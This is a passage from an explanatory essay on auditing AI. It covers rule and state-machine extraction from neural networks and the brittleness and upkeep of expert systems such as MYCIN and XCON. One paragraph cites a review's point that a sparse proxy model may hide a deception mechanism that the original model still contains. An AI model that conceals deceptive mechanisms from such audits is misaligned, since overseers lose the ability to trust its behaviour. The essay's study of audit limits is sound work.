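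Some of the fidelity figures also look better than they are. In the data on breast cancer by tissue, 91.3 percent of the cases belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be more accurate than using any of the extracted rule sets, which were at most 89.4 percent accurate.

Repeated extractions can also produce very different rules. On the puzzle, REM-D produced a mean of 3,337 rules, with a standard deviation of 6,281. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the trees used at each step, which change a lot when their training data changes a little. More samples may help, since *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) gives a theorem suggesting that the trees from its method become more stable as the number of sampled cases grows.

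### What a sample can establish

Suppose that the rules and the network agree on all of 20,000 fresh test cases. If they really disagreed on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be

(1 − p)^20,000

This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3 / 20,000, or 0.015 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, the true rate of disagreement is at most 0.015 percent. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, that rate would mean 150 disagreements a day.

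The cases must be fresh because a tree can match the cases it learned from by luck. If H is the number of trees the method could have produced, then with confidence 1 − δ, every tree that matches all n training cases disagrees with the network on at most this share of new ones:

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / n

A tree with 15 questions, each testing one of 20 predicates, can take about 2 × 10³¹ forms, so ln H is about 72. With n = 20,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 75 / 20,000, or about 0.38 percent, which is 25 times the limit from fresh cases. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of guarantee to trees that get a few training cases wrong. They used it to extract trees from BERT-family language models and study which occupations the models associate with men or women. Their proof assumes that some tree of the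 permitted kind matches the model exactly, which is hard to know in advance.

These limits hold only if future cases come from the same source as the sample. Suppose .tmp files outside the temporary folder make up one in 100,000 files on the test computers. A sample of 20,000 files then has an 82 percent chance of containing none, in which case rules that disagree with the network on every such file could still get a perfect test result. If the agent then moves to a computer where such files make up one in fifty, those rules will disagree with the network 2 percent of the time.

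With agents, it isn't obvious which situations to compare the rules and the network on. Bewley distinguishes three sources: situations that arise when the network is in control, those that arise when the rules are in control, and those that someone selects as important. Each gives a different fidelity score. For a safety audit, the third lets the auditor include rare cases where an error would be serious, but it leaves out any the auditor hasn't thought of.

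### Zhou's dilemma

Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong, and Zhou had encountered this conflict in earlier work. An extraction method Zhou helped build gave either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings. Andrews and colleagues had proposed criteria that included both but gave no way to choose between them, so Zhou based the choice on the purpose of the extraction.

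In Bewley's simulated driving example, the largest trees matched the policies they imitated on more than 99.9 percent of unseen test cases. Medium-sized trees were less faithful but about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Someone improving a mediocre set of rules can ignore Zhou's dilemma for quite a while. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, most disagreements between the tree and the network were the tree's mistakes, and correcting those would have raised both fidelity and accuracy. On the promoter task, only the tree was wrong on 8.65 percent of cases, and only the network was wrong on 5.65 percent. On the other three tasks, only 1.4 to 2.5 percent of cases forced a choice between fidelity and accuracy. But the few cases that do force a choice are the network's errors, which matter most when the rules serve as a guard.

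### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a network with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it. If a surrogate matches the network 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them.

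Rudin's second argument applies even when the surrogate's outputs match the original model's. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could then predict the scores well from race even though COMPAS never used it.

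The file-clearing agent could mislead an auditor in the same way. If a computer's temporary folder contains only .tmp files and there are none elsewhere, "delete .tmp files that are not in use" and "delete files in the temporary folder that are not in use" always agree. The two rules have the same fidelity, and an auditor can't tell from the files on that computer which describes the agent better. On a computer with a thesis chapter saved as a .tmp file in the documents folder, only the first rule would delete it.

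*NN2Rules* extracts rules that reproduce some networks perfectly, so Rudin's claim that every surrogate must be wrong is not literally true. The claim does usually hold for surrogates short enough to read. Rudin also infers that a network with a perfect explanation must itself be interpretable, but this doesn't follow when the explanation has 12,802 rules.

Another reply is to train a surrogate specifically to be faithful and report how faithful it is. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) did this with a simple 50,000-parameter surrogate for a 6-million-parameter network that assigns medical codes. The paper covers one task and one English-language data set, and it concedes that the surrogate might have to be more complex or less faithful if the network were harder to imitate.

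A user who has both models can also run them on each case and disregard the surrogate when they disagree. This largely solves the problem of not knowing which tenth of cases they disagree on. It doesn't help when a surrogate matches the network's output for the wrong reason, as in the COMPAS dispute. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and would prefer to build an interpretable model from the start. Rudin cites a three-rule model that used age and the number of past crimes to predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. An auditor who has to assess an existing agent may not be able to replace it with an interpretable model.

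### State machines from networks with memory

The networks discussed so far treat each case separately. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its internal state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. If-then rules about a single input can't describe this memory well, so researchers extract finite state machines instead. A finite state machine has a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state. Its current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to. It accepts a sequence if it is in a state marked as accepting when the sequence ends.

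For example, a machine that accepts sequences of a's and b's without three a's in a row needs to remember only whether it has just read zero, one or two a's in a row. Each b resets the count to zero, and a third consecutive a puts the machine in a rejecting state that it never leaves.

The usual way to extract such a machine is by clustering. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record its internal state after every symbol.
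2. Group internal states that lie close together, and treat each group as one state of the machine.
3. For each group and symbol, draw an arrow to the group where the network most often goes next.
4. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts most of the sequences that end there.

An older variant divides the range of each internal number into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per number, a network with 50 internal numbers has 2⁵⁰ possible groups, or about a million billion.

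One of Kolen's two objections to these methods in *Fool's Gold* is that clustering groups situations whose numbers are close, even though close numbers can lead to very different outputs later. In the theory of state machines, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. It outputs A if the result is below one third, B if it is in the middle third, and C if it is above two thirds. Starting from 0.100 and 0.101, the outputs are the same for seven steps. At the eighth, the numbers are 0.600 and 0.856, so the outputs are B and C.

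Kolen showed the same effect in a small recurrent network. A thousand starting states within 0.01 of a central point gave different outputs after seven steps, and after fifty they had spread over the network's whole range. Grouping the states more finely only delays this divergence. The extracted machine eventually needs two transitions from the same state for the same symbol, and nothing determines which one to follow.

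The second objection is that the observer's choice of groups determines what kind of machine seems to be at work. Kolen imagines a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. Each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Describing the sequences from wheels of every speed requires a machine that can count the r's without limit, which a finite state machine can't do. If the observer adds a third region in the centre, the description requires a still more powerful machine, although the wheels are the same.

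Kolen made an exception for engineers who extract a machine and then throw the network away, since the network's inner workings no longer matter. The objections therefore apply much more to using the machine to explain the network than to using it as a replacement. They also show only what can happen, because Kolen chose the example network's weights to make it unstable. A network trained on a task may be much more stable.

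### Extraction by asking questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does not fix the groups in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns a state machine from two kinds of queries: whether a given sequence should be accepted, and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, L* needs a counterexample.

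Running the network answers the first kind of question. The second kind is too hard to answer exactly, so the method divides the network's internal states into a few groups to build a rough machine, and compares it with the one L* proposed. When the two machines give different answers for a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If L*'s machine is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, its groups were too coarse, and the method splits one of them. This partly answers Kolen's second objection, because every split depends on evidence from the network, but the researcher still chooses to describe the network as a finite state machine.

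On the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven simple languages, the method recovered the correct machine from each network in under two seconds. For networks that had learned random ten-state machines, the extracted machines agreed with the networks about 99.9 percent of the time, even on sequences of 1,000 symbols. An alternative method, which cuts each internal number into two intervals, failed to produce a complete machine for those networks in 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

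The method also found errors in networks that had passed all their tests. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100 percent on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The search took 1.6 seconds to find that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets from about 44,600 examples, again with a perfect score. The search first found a series of balanced counterexamples, each nested more deeply than the last, and then an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted.

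Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" and cite an earlier network that made no errors on 2.2 million development examples but made occasional errors in a blind test of 240,000. By the arithmetic above, 2.2 million fresh cases without an error would imply at most about one error in every three blind tests of that size. The development examples may have influenced the choice of network and so no longer been fresh, or the two sets may have differed.

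Finding an error was easier than describing the network. For the email network, the last machine that L* proposed before the extraction ran out of time had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training examples. L* can't tolerate noise, so it builds larger and larger machines when a network's behaviour is messy. Even when the two machines agree completely, the method doesn't prove that they match the network.

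*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) presents a method that needs only a fixed set of sequences. It starts with a machine that stores the network's answers, with a separate state for every beginning of every sequence. It then merges two states if the network gives the same answer in both and its internal numbers are almost the same. From 300 sequences, the method recovered the exact machine for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 57.4 percent for clustering, which is close to chance.

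They also found that extraction became easier if training continued after the network had reached a perfect score, possibly because further training pushes the internal numbers towards their extremes, making the network behave more like a machine with a limited number of states. This is some evidence that Kolen's unstable networks aren't typical of trained ones. But none of these languages needs more than four states, and two networks with identical test scores could still differ a lot in how easy they were to describe.

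### Simplified transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, look back over earlier parts of a text instead of updating a single internal state. At each position, an "attention head" compares lists of numbers to determine which earlier positions to use. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) simplified those lists, either by replacing each with the nearest of a few typical ones or by keeping only the directions in which they varied most. It then compared the simplified model with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

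Their first transformers learned to match 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. With the lists reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so an auditor who relied on the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't happen. Another simplification let each position use only the one earlier position with the highest score. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have made the original look safer than it was.

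The results were similar for models trained to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified models were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on Java with deeper nesting. The largest gap came from one attention head that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the program. When the researchers simplified that head, agreement with the original on repeated names was 75 percent for Java and as low as 61 percent for the other languages.

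Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that stand out most in the sample used to build it, and may lose features that matter in unfamiliar cases because they are too faint in that sample. Including unfamiliar cases in the sample might help with some of them. The researchers simplified one part at a time in models with only two or four layers, so simplifying several parts of a larger model at once could widen the gaps between the simplification and the model.

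*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this the "proxy fidelity problem". Researchers now often study a large model through a sparser one trained to reproduce its internal values. The review argues that if they find no mechanism for deception in the sparse model, they can conclude only that they didn't find one there. The original could still contain one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods.

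## Why did expert systems fail on cases their rules did not foresee?

People write an expert system's rules directly, so it has no source network to imitate. In the 1970s some of these programs gave advice as good as a specialist's. But their rules rarely recorded the reasons behind them, and on cases the rule writers hadn't considered, the programs could give dangerous advice with no sign that anything was wrong.

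### Building an expert system

The best-documented example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. It covered infections of the blood and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Specialists supplied the medical knowledge, and "knowledge engineers" helped them turn it into rules. (According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering".)

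*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, divides this work into three stages. The engineer and the expert first decide which facts and conclusions the rules can mention. They then write a first set of rules, which is often too general. Finally, they run the program on real cases, and whenever the expert rejects a conclusion, they find the rules responsible, change them and try again. Experts found faults more easily this way than by considering the rules abstractly. MYCIN eventually had about 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables.

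This kind of testing corrects only the mistakes that the test cases expose. The team counted how often each rule applied. A rule that never applied might cover a rare condition or contain an error that kept it from applying, and the engineers had to work out which. The process was so slow that knowledge acquisition became the field's main bottleneck.

### One rule at work

MYCIN's Rule 543 concerns corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system. In simplified form:

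the patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids → the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*

The numbers are certainty factors, the experts' rough estimates of how much the conditions strengthen the case for treating each bacterium. They combine how likely the bacterium is with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

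x + y(1 − x)

Another rule gave *E. coli* 0.2 if the patient was an alcoholic. For an alcoholic patient on corticosteroids, the total would be 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Two rules worth 0.1 each would give 0.19, just short of the 0.2 a bacterium needed for MYCIN to consider it further.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find the possible causes of an infection, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about causes and checked the conditions of each. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN had to establish whether a patient was receiving corticosteroids to decide whether Rule 543 applied. Under one rule, a patient who wasn't immunosuppressed wasn't receiving them. Under another, a patient who wasn't a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, wasn't immunosuppressed. MYCIN therefore asked the physician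 whether the patient was a compromised host. The physician answered no, so Rule 543 did not apply.

When MYCIN displayed a question, the physician could type "WHY" to see the rule that had prompted it, and type it again to see the rule behind that one. These explanations made MYCIN unusually easy to inspect. But MYCIN had no question specifically about corticosteroids, so a physician who overlooked them when answering the general question would have got no reminder.

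### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules chose the cases from hospital records, making sure they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer program.

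| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
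| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, only two ratings ahead of the best faculty specialist. This is good evidence that it matched the specialists but weak evidence that it surpassed them. In the three cases where it did not get most evaluators' approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and in one of those cases four of the eight evaluators had prescribed the same. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. The physicians who treated the patients had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and one or none would have been enough in six of them.

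All ten patients had meningitis, so the evaluation tested MYCIN only on the kind of problem its rules were written for. Rule-based systems also worked well in other fields within such limits. The Stanford group removed the medical rules and reused the rest of the program, as EMYCIN, to interpret lung function tests and advise engineers on structural analysis. Other rule-based systems, such as XCON, which configured computer orders, went into daily commercial use.

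*Major Lessons from This Work* describes the problems that suited EMYCIN. They had a fixed list of possible answers, a single set of data to interpret, and a small vocabulary that could describe everything relevant. They were also narrow enough for a team to build and refine the rules in a reasonable time. It helped that several answers could be acceptable, as in MYCIN's case.

MYCIN was never used on the wards, even in a trial. Physicians had to answer 50 or 60 typed questions per consultation, some of them about data already stored on other computers in the same building. They couldn't enter an important fact until the relevant question came up. The program needed expensive machines, it covered too few diseases to justify the cost, and the project's medical collaborators were leaving. The team stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared.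 Its members had assumed that physicians would adopt a program that performed well on a real problem, and later called this assumption naive.

### A rule without its reason

Another of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, found that this rule left out every step of the reasoning behind it. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the child's teeth, which is undesirable, so physicians should avoid giving it to young children.

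The rule works well as a constraint because it prohibits a specific action, and anyone who knows the patient's age and the prescribed drug can check whether a prescription complies. But suppose a young child has an infection that will be fatal without tetracycline. A physician who knows that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth can decide to break it to save the child's life. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether to make an exception. The rule would have the same wording if tetracycline caused fatal reactions in young children, and breaking it would then be a mistake.

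Wallis and Shortliffe give another example from MYCIN. One rule guided the choice of carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but left out the fact that the two work better in combination against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A physician thinking of dropping one of them would need to know that.

Even the conditions of a rule could mislead a reader about its purpose. The rule about alcoholic patients applied only to people over 17. Clancey explains that this age limit reflected a social assumption that minors aren't alcoholics, though it looks like a medical finding. The limit spared physicians a pointless question about most children, but it also kept the rule from applying to a 16-year-old alcoholic, for whom the medical argument would be the same.

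Writing the reason next to each rule would help only partly. Clancey points out that an explanation can always go deeper (the one for tetracycline soon leads into the chemistry of bonding) and that physicians often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed. The reason for a correct rule can also be wrong. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited the explanation, but the sign was still useful.

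Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. This took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules, because the rules didn't show what each condition was for.

Knowing the reason behind a rule matters most when circumstances change. *Coccidioides*, an organism that can cause meningitis, normally infected people who had been in California's San Joaquin Valley. Cases then appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who hadn't travelled to the valley, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A program that only associated the disease with travel couldn't make sense of these cases as physicians could, because physicians understood how the disease spread.

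### Brittleness

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually didn't detect when a case exceeded their limits. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for example, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had no rules about treating the diarrhoea and could not represent death. McCarthy had entered the case as a test, and he expected that a physician would notice the omission.

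Unfamiliar cases didn't always produce bad advice. Physicians came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the team had finished MYCIN, and when McCarthy entered a bacterium that wasn't on its list, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". That was unhelpful but safe, since the physician knew to look elsewhere. Cholera was more dangerous because its bacterium was on the list and MYCIN had a drug to recommend. McCarthy also entered a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, for a male patient. MYCIN accepted the sample even though it had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant.

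The team had tried to protect MYCIN against errors by giving it several lines of reasoning to the same conclusion, so that a few wrong or missing rules would make little difference. This works when errors are scattered, but not when every line of reasoning omits the same thing, as MYCIN's did with the treatment of diarrhoea.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) traced the brittleness of expert systems to a lack of general knowledge. When people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on broader facts about the world, and then on analogies with other situations, but expert systems could do neither.

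John Holland, a computer scientist who studied adaptation, favoured a different remedy. In a 1986 passage that Bull and Kovacs quote in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Holland and his colleagues proposed rule-based programs that generate new rules and test how well their existing ones work. These "classifier systems" could adapt to situations their designers hadn't foreseen. But a program that learns from results may have to fail before it improves, so the first cholera patient would still receive the wrong treatment unless the program's existing rules already suited cholera.

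### Cyc's attempt to add common sense

Lenat's remedy was to write the general knowledge down in Cyc, a project that began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas. The team planned to spend a decade entering facts, rules of thumb and ways of reasoning with them. Many were things an encyclopedia leaves out because readers already know them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. With enough of this knowledge, a program might work out that a two-week treatment is useless to someone who will die within days.

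Lenat and colleagues also expected a large store of knowledge to be easier to expand than a small one. An engineer could copy a similar entry and change the details, and the program could suggest entries by analogy. For example, if it had matched medicine with warfare and contained a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could propose a medical counterpart. They expected the program to eventually have enough knowledge to learn by reading.

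Forecasts for the Cyc project were optimistic. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that it might finish within another five years. Lenat (1995) recalled expecting the program to begin learning from text and examples in the mid-1990s, although the founders had started "knowing we had little chance of success".

In an essay excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu reports that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc achieved general intelligence, and thinks the secrecy of Cycorp, the company behind it, made matters worse. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much Cyc could do.

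Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to explain the reasoning behind each match. Although Cyc held common-sense knowledge built up over three decades, its developers first had to add new information and build a new interface, the kind of specialised work that other expert systems required.

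*Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* is more sympathetic. Marcus doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but argues that machines still need to represent common sense and reason with it. Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from text, though not as rules that an auditor can read. Cyc's history is strong evidence against writing common sense down by hand, but it doesn't show whether a program that actually had such knowledge would be less brittle.

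### Do experts report what they know?

The builders of Cyc and MYCIN assumed that people could state their knowledge if someone asked patiently enough. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen rejected this in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), drawing on their experience with GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They claimed that experts justify a judgement rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context, including who is asking and which other conclusions seem possible at the time.

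The owner of the file-clearing agent could run into this problem. If a knowledge engineer asked why the agent should delete a leftover download but keep a thesis chapter, the owner might say that the download is in the temporary folder and the chapter isn't. That answer correctly distinguishes the two files. But if the engineer turned it into the rule "delete files in the temporary folder", the agent would also delete the draft rescued from a crash, which is in the same folder. Asked about the draft, the owner would give a different reason, perhaps that no other copy exists. The owner didn't mention this earlier because nothing in the first comparison made it relevant.

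On this view, interviewing experts for longer won't produce a complete set of rules, because new cases keep requiring new justifications. Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, links each correction to the case that prompted it.

*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of how knowledge was gathered for these systems, also found that engineers often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. Clancey saw physicians justify their rules so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they consciously followed. He later concluded in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (1993) that people can offer any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances change. According to *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further and argued that human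 knowledge is fundamentally impossible to reproduce in symbols because it depends on context.

MYCIN's results count against the strongest version of this argument. Its rules came from experts' statements, and it performed as well as experts within its field. Experts' justifications can therefore be a good enough basis for rules when the cases stay similar and experts can correct the rules by looking at examples. Compton and Jansen's argument is more convincing when the context changes. It applies equally to people who hand-write predicates for language-model agents, since they too choose conditions with particular failures in mind.

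Rules extracted from a network lack even these partial justifications. An expert who says a drug is "not for children under eight" can usually mention its effect on teeth, which a maintainer can then look into. An extracted rule gives only the conditions that accompany an output, and the association may be coincidental, as it may have been for race in the surrogate for COMPAS. However, a network can label thousands of invented cases, as it does for TREPAN, whereas an expert would get tired.

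Running a neural network on more cases doesn't reveal the reason behind a rule extracted from it. Suppose a network trained on past prescriptions avoids tetracycline for young children, and an extraction algorithm turns that pattern into a rule. An auditor could test the network on the case of a child who will die without the drug. If the network prescribes it, the training data may have included similar emergencies, or the network may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar case. If it doesn't, the auditor still can't tell whether the rule is meant to protect the child's teeth or the child's life.

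## What did it take to keep rule bases correct?

A correct rule can become wrong when a product, a drug code or a customer's needs change. The companies and hospitals that relied on expert systems spent years updating their rules to keep up with such changes, and the work got harder as the number of rules grew. Rules extracted from a neural network need the same upkeep, plus rechecking whenever the network is retrained.

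### R1's first two years

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose a VAX computer's parts from about 420 components, such as disk drives, cabinets and cables, so most orders were unique. Technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. After Digital failed to automate this work with conventional programs, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a rule-based program called R1, which Digital renamed XCON.

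McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that the April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that this was half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, because special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

Digital tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first result and about an hour on most of the others, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put R1 into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. Instead, factory staff reported problems with about 40 percent of orders between May and December. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three groups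 were faults in R1's rules or component data, so roughly 24 percent of orders had exposed such a fault. The rate in the test was the same if each of the 12 mistakes was in a different order. Fixing those mistakes had apparently done little to prevent errors in the next few thousand configurations R1 might have to produce, and McDermott concluded that R1 had been run on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

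Correcting mistakes accounted for less than a third of the growth that followed. R1 grew from about 500 rules in June 1980, after a rewrite, to about 850 in December. About 100 of the new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed, and the other 250 met demands that the original program hadn't been built to handle. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. R1 added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but a diagram that included them was useless for assembly. About 50 rules were added to make R1 configure such orders a second time without the extra parts. Customers' special requirements took another 100 rules, and floor plans took 100 more.

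Digital set up a group of 12 to look after R1. Five maintained and developed the rules, three collected component data, three worked on fitting R1 into the company's procedures, and one managed the rest. The rule maintainers each needed about three months to learn R1's programming language. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, reports that the group could take over maintenance only after about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later created a training programme for maintainers, with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship.

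### How one rule can change another

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, called the job of refining and extending a rule-based program "quite easy". Adding a rule was easy, but it could change what the existing rules did. Several rules often applied to the same situation, and R1 had to choose one. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and some further ones as well, R1 used the more specific rule. Two of its rules for power supplies, much simplified, show the effect:

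a module is in the cabinet, and a power supply is available → install the supply

a unibus adaptor is in the cabinet, and a power supply and a regulator are available → install the supply and the regulator

A unibus adaptor is a kind of module, so the first rule seems to cover it, but the second rule takes precedence whenever both apply. Whoever added the second rule therefore changed the effect of the first without editing it.

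Now suppose a maintainer restricts the second rule to a new type of cabinet. Adaptors in older cabinets then fall back to the first rule and get a supply with no regulator. A reviewer who looked only at the edited rule would see nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the first rule, which the maintainer didn't change.

R1 limited such surprises by dividing its work into 84 "contexts", such as assigning power supplies, with about eight rules each. A rule could apply only while its context was active. The rules still became more tangled, and a year later McDermott wrote that adding knowledge bit by bit was likely to leave a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. When the team rewrote R1 in 1980, the number of rules fell from about 750 to 500, although the new version could do more. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, replacing groups of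 special rules with general ones, and simplifying R1's strategies. The rewrite took four person-months, and McDermott expected R1 to need another rewrite.

### XCON at 6,200 rules

The program kept growing as Digital extended it to more of its computers. The figures for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. The last figure comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

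| Date | Rules (approximate) |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The system still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was becoming increasingly hard to change.

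Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. RIME required programmers to state the part each rule played in a decision: proposing actions, eliminating unsuitable ones, choosing among those that remained, or carrying out the choice. For the power supplies, a maintainer could write a rule that eliminates any arrangement in which an adaptor has no regulator. That rule would still work if someone later changed the rules that propose arrangements, whereas the old special rule worked only as long as it took precedence. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so their study could not show whether the system would stay manageable after years of changes.

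XCON was worth maintaining for Digital. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page that gives no source for its figures, reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and savings of $25 million a year. In 1989, Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital put the return from the company's configuration systems at more than $40 million a year. O'Connor had been XCON's main sponsor, and outsiders can't easily check such estimates. But a fraction of either sum would have paid for a large maintenance group, which few rule bases can count on.

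### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

A rule base can become hard to maintain with only a few hundred rules. GARVAN-ES1, the thyroid-test program that led Compton and Jansen to doubt experts' accounts of their own reasoning, went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. By the time it had grown to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, its maintainers could add only about two rules a day. Compton and Jansen blamed the use of experts' justifications out of context. A condition added to correct one patient's report could make the report wrong for another patient whom the expert hadn't been thinking about.

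Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, points out that builders of earlier systems gave little thought to maintenance because they expected a thorough initial analysis to produce a complete model. Ripple-down rules are instead designed for an expert who will keep finding mistakes, so the method restricts what each correction can affect.

Suppose that the owner of the file-clearing agent replaces it with ripple-down rules. At first there is only a default, which is to keep every file. Three files then prompt corrections:

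1. The leftover of today's download comes up, and the default would keep it. The owner wants it deleted because it is in the temporary folder. "If in the temporary folder, delete" becomes an exception to the default, and the program stores the download alongside the new rule.
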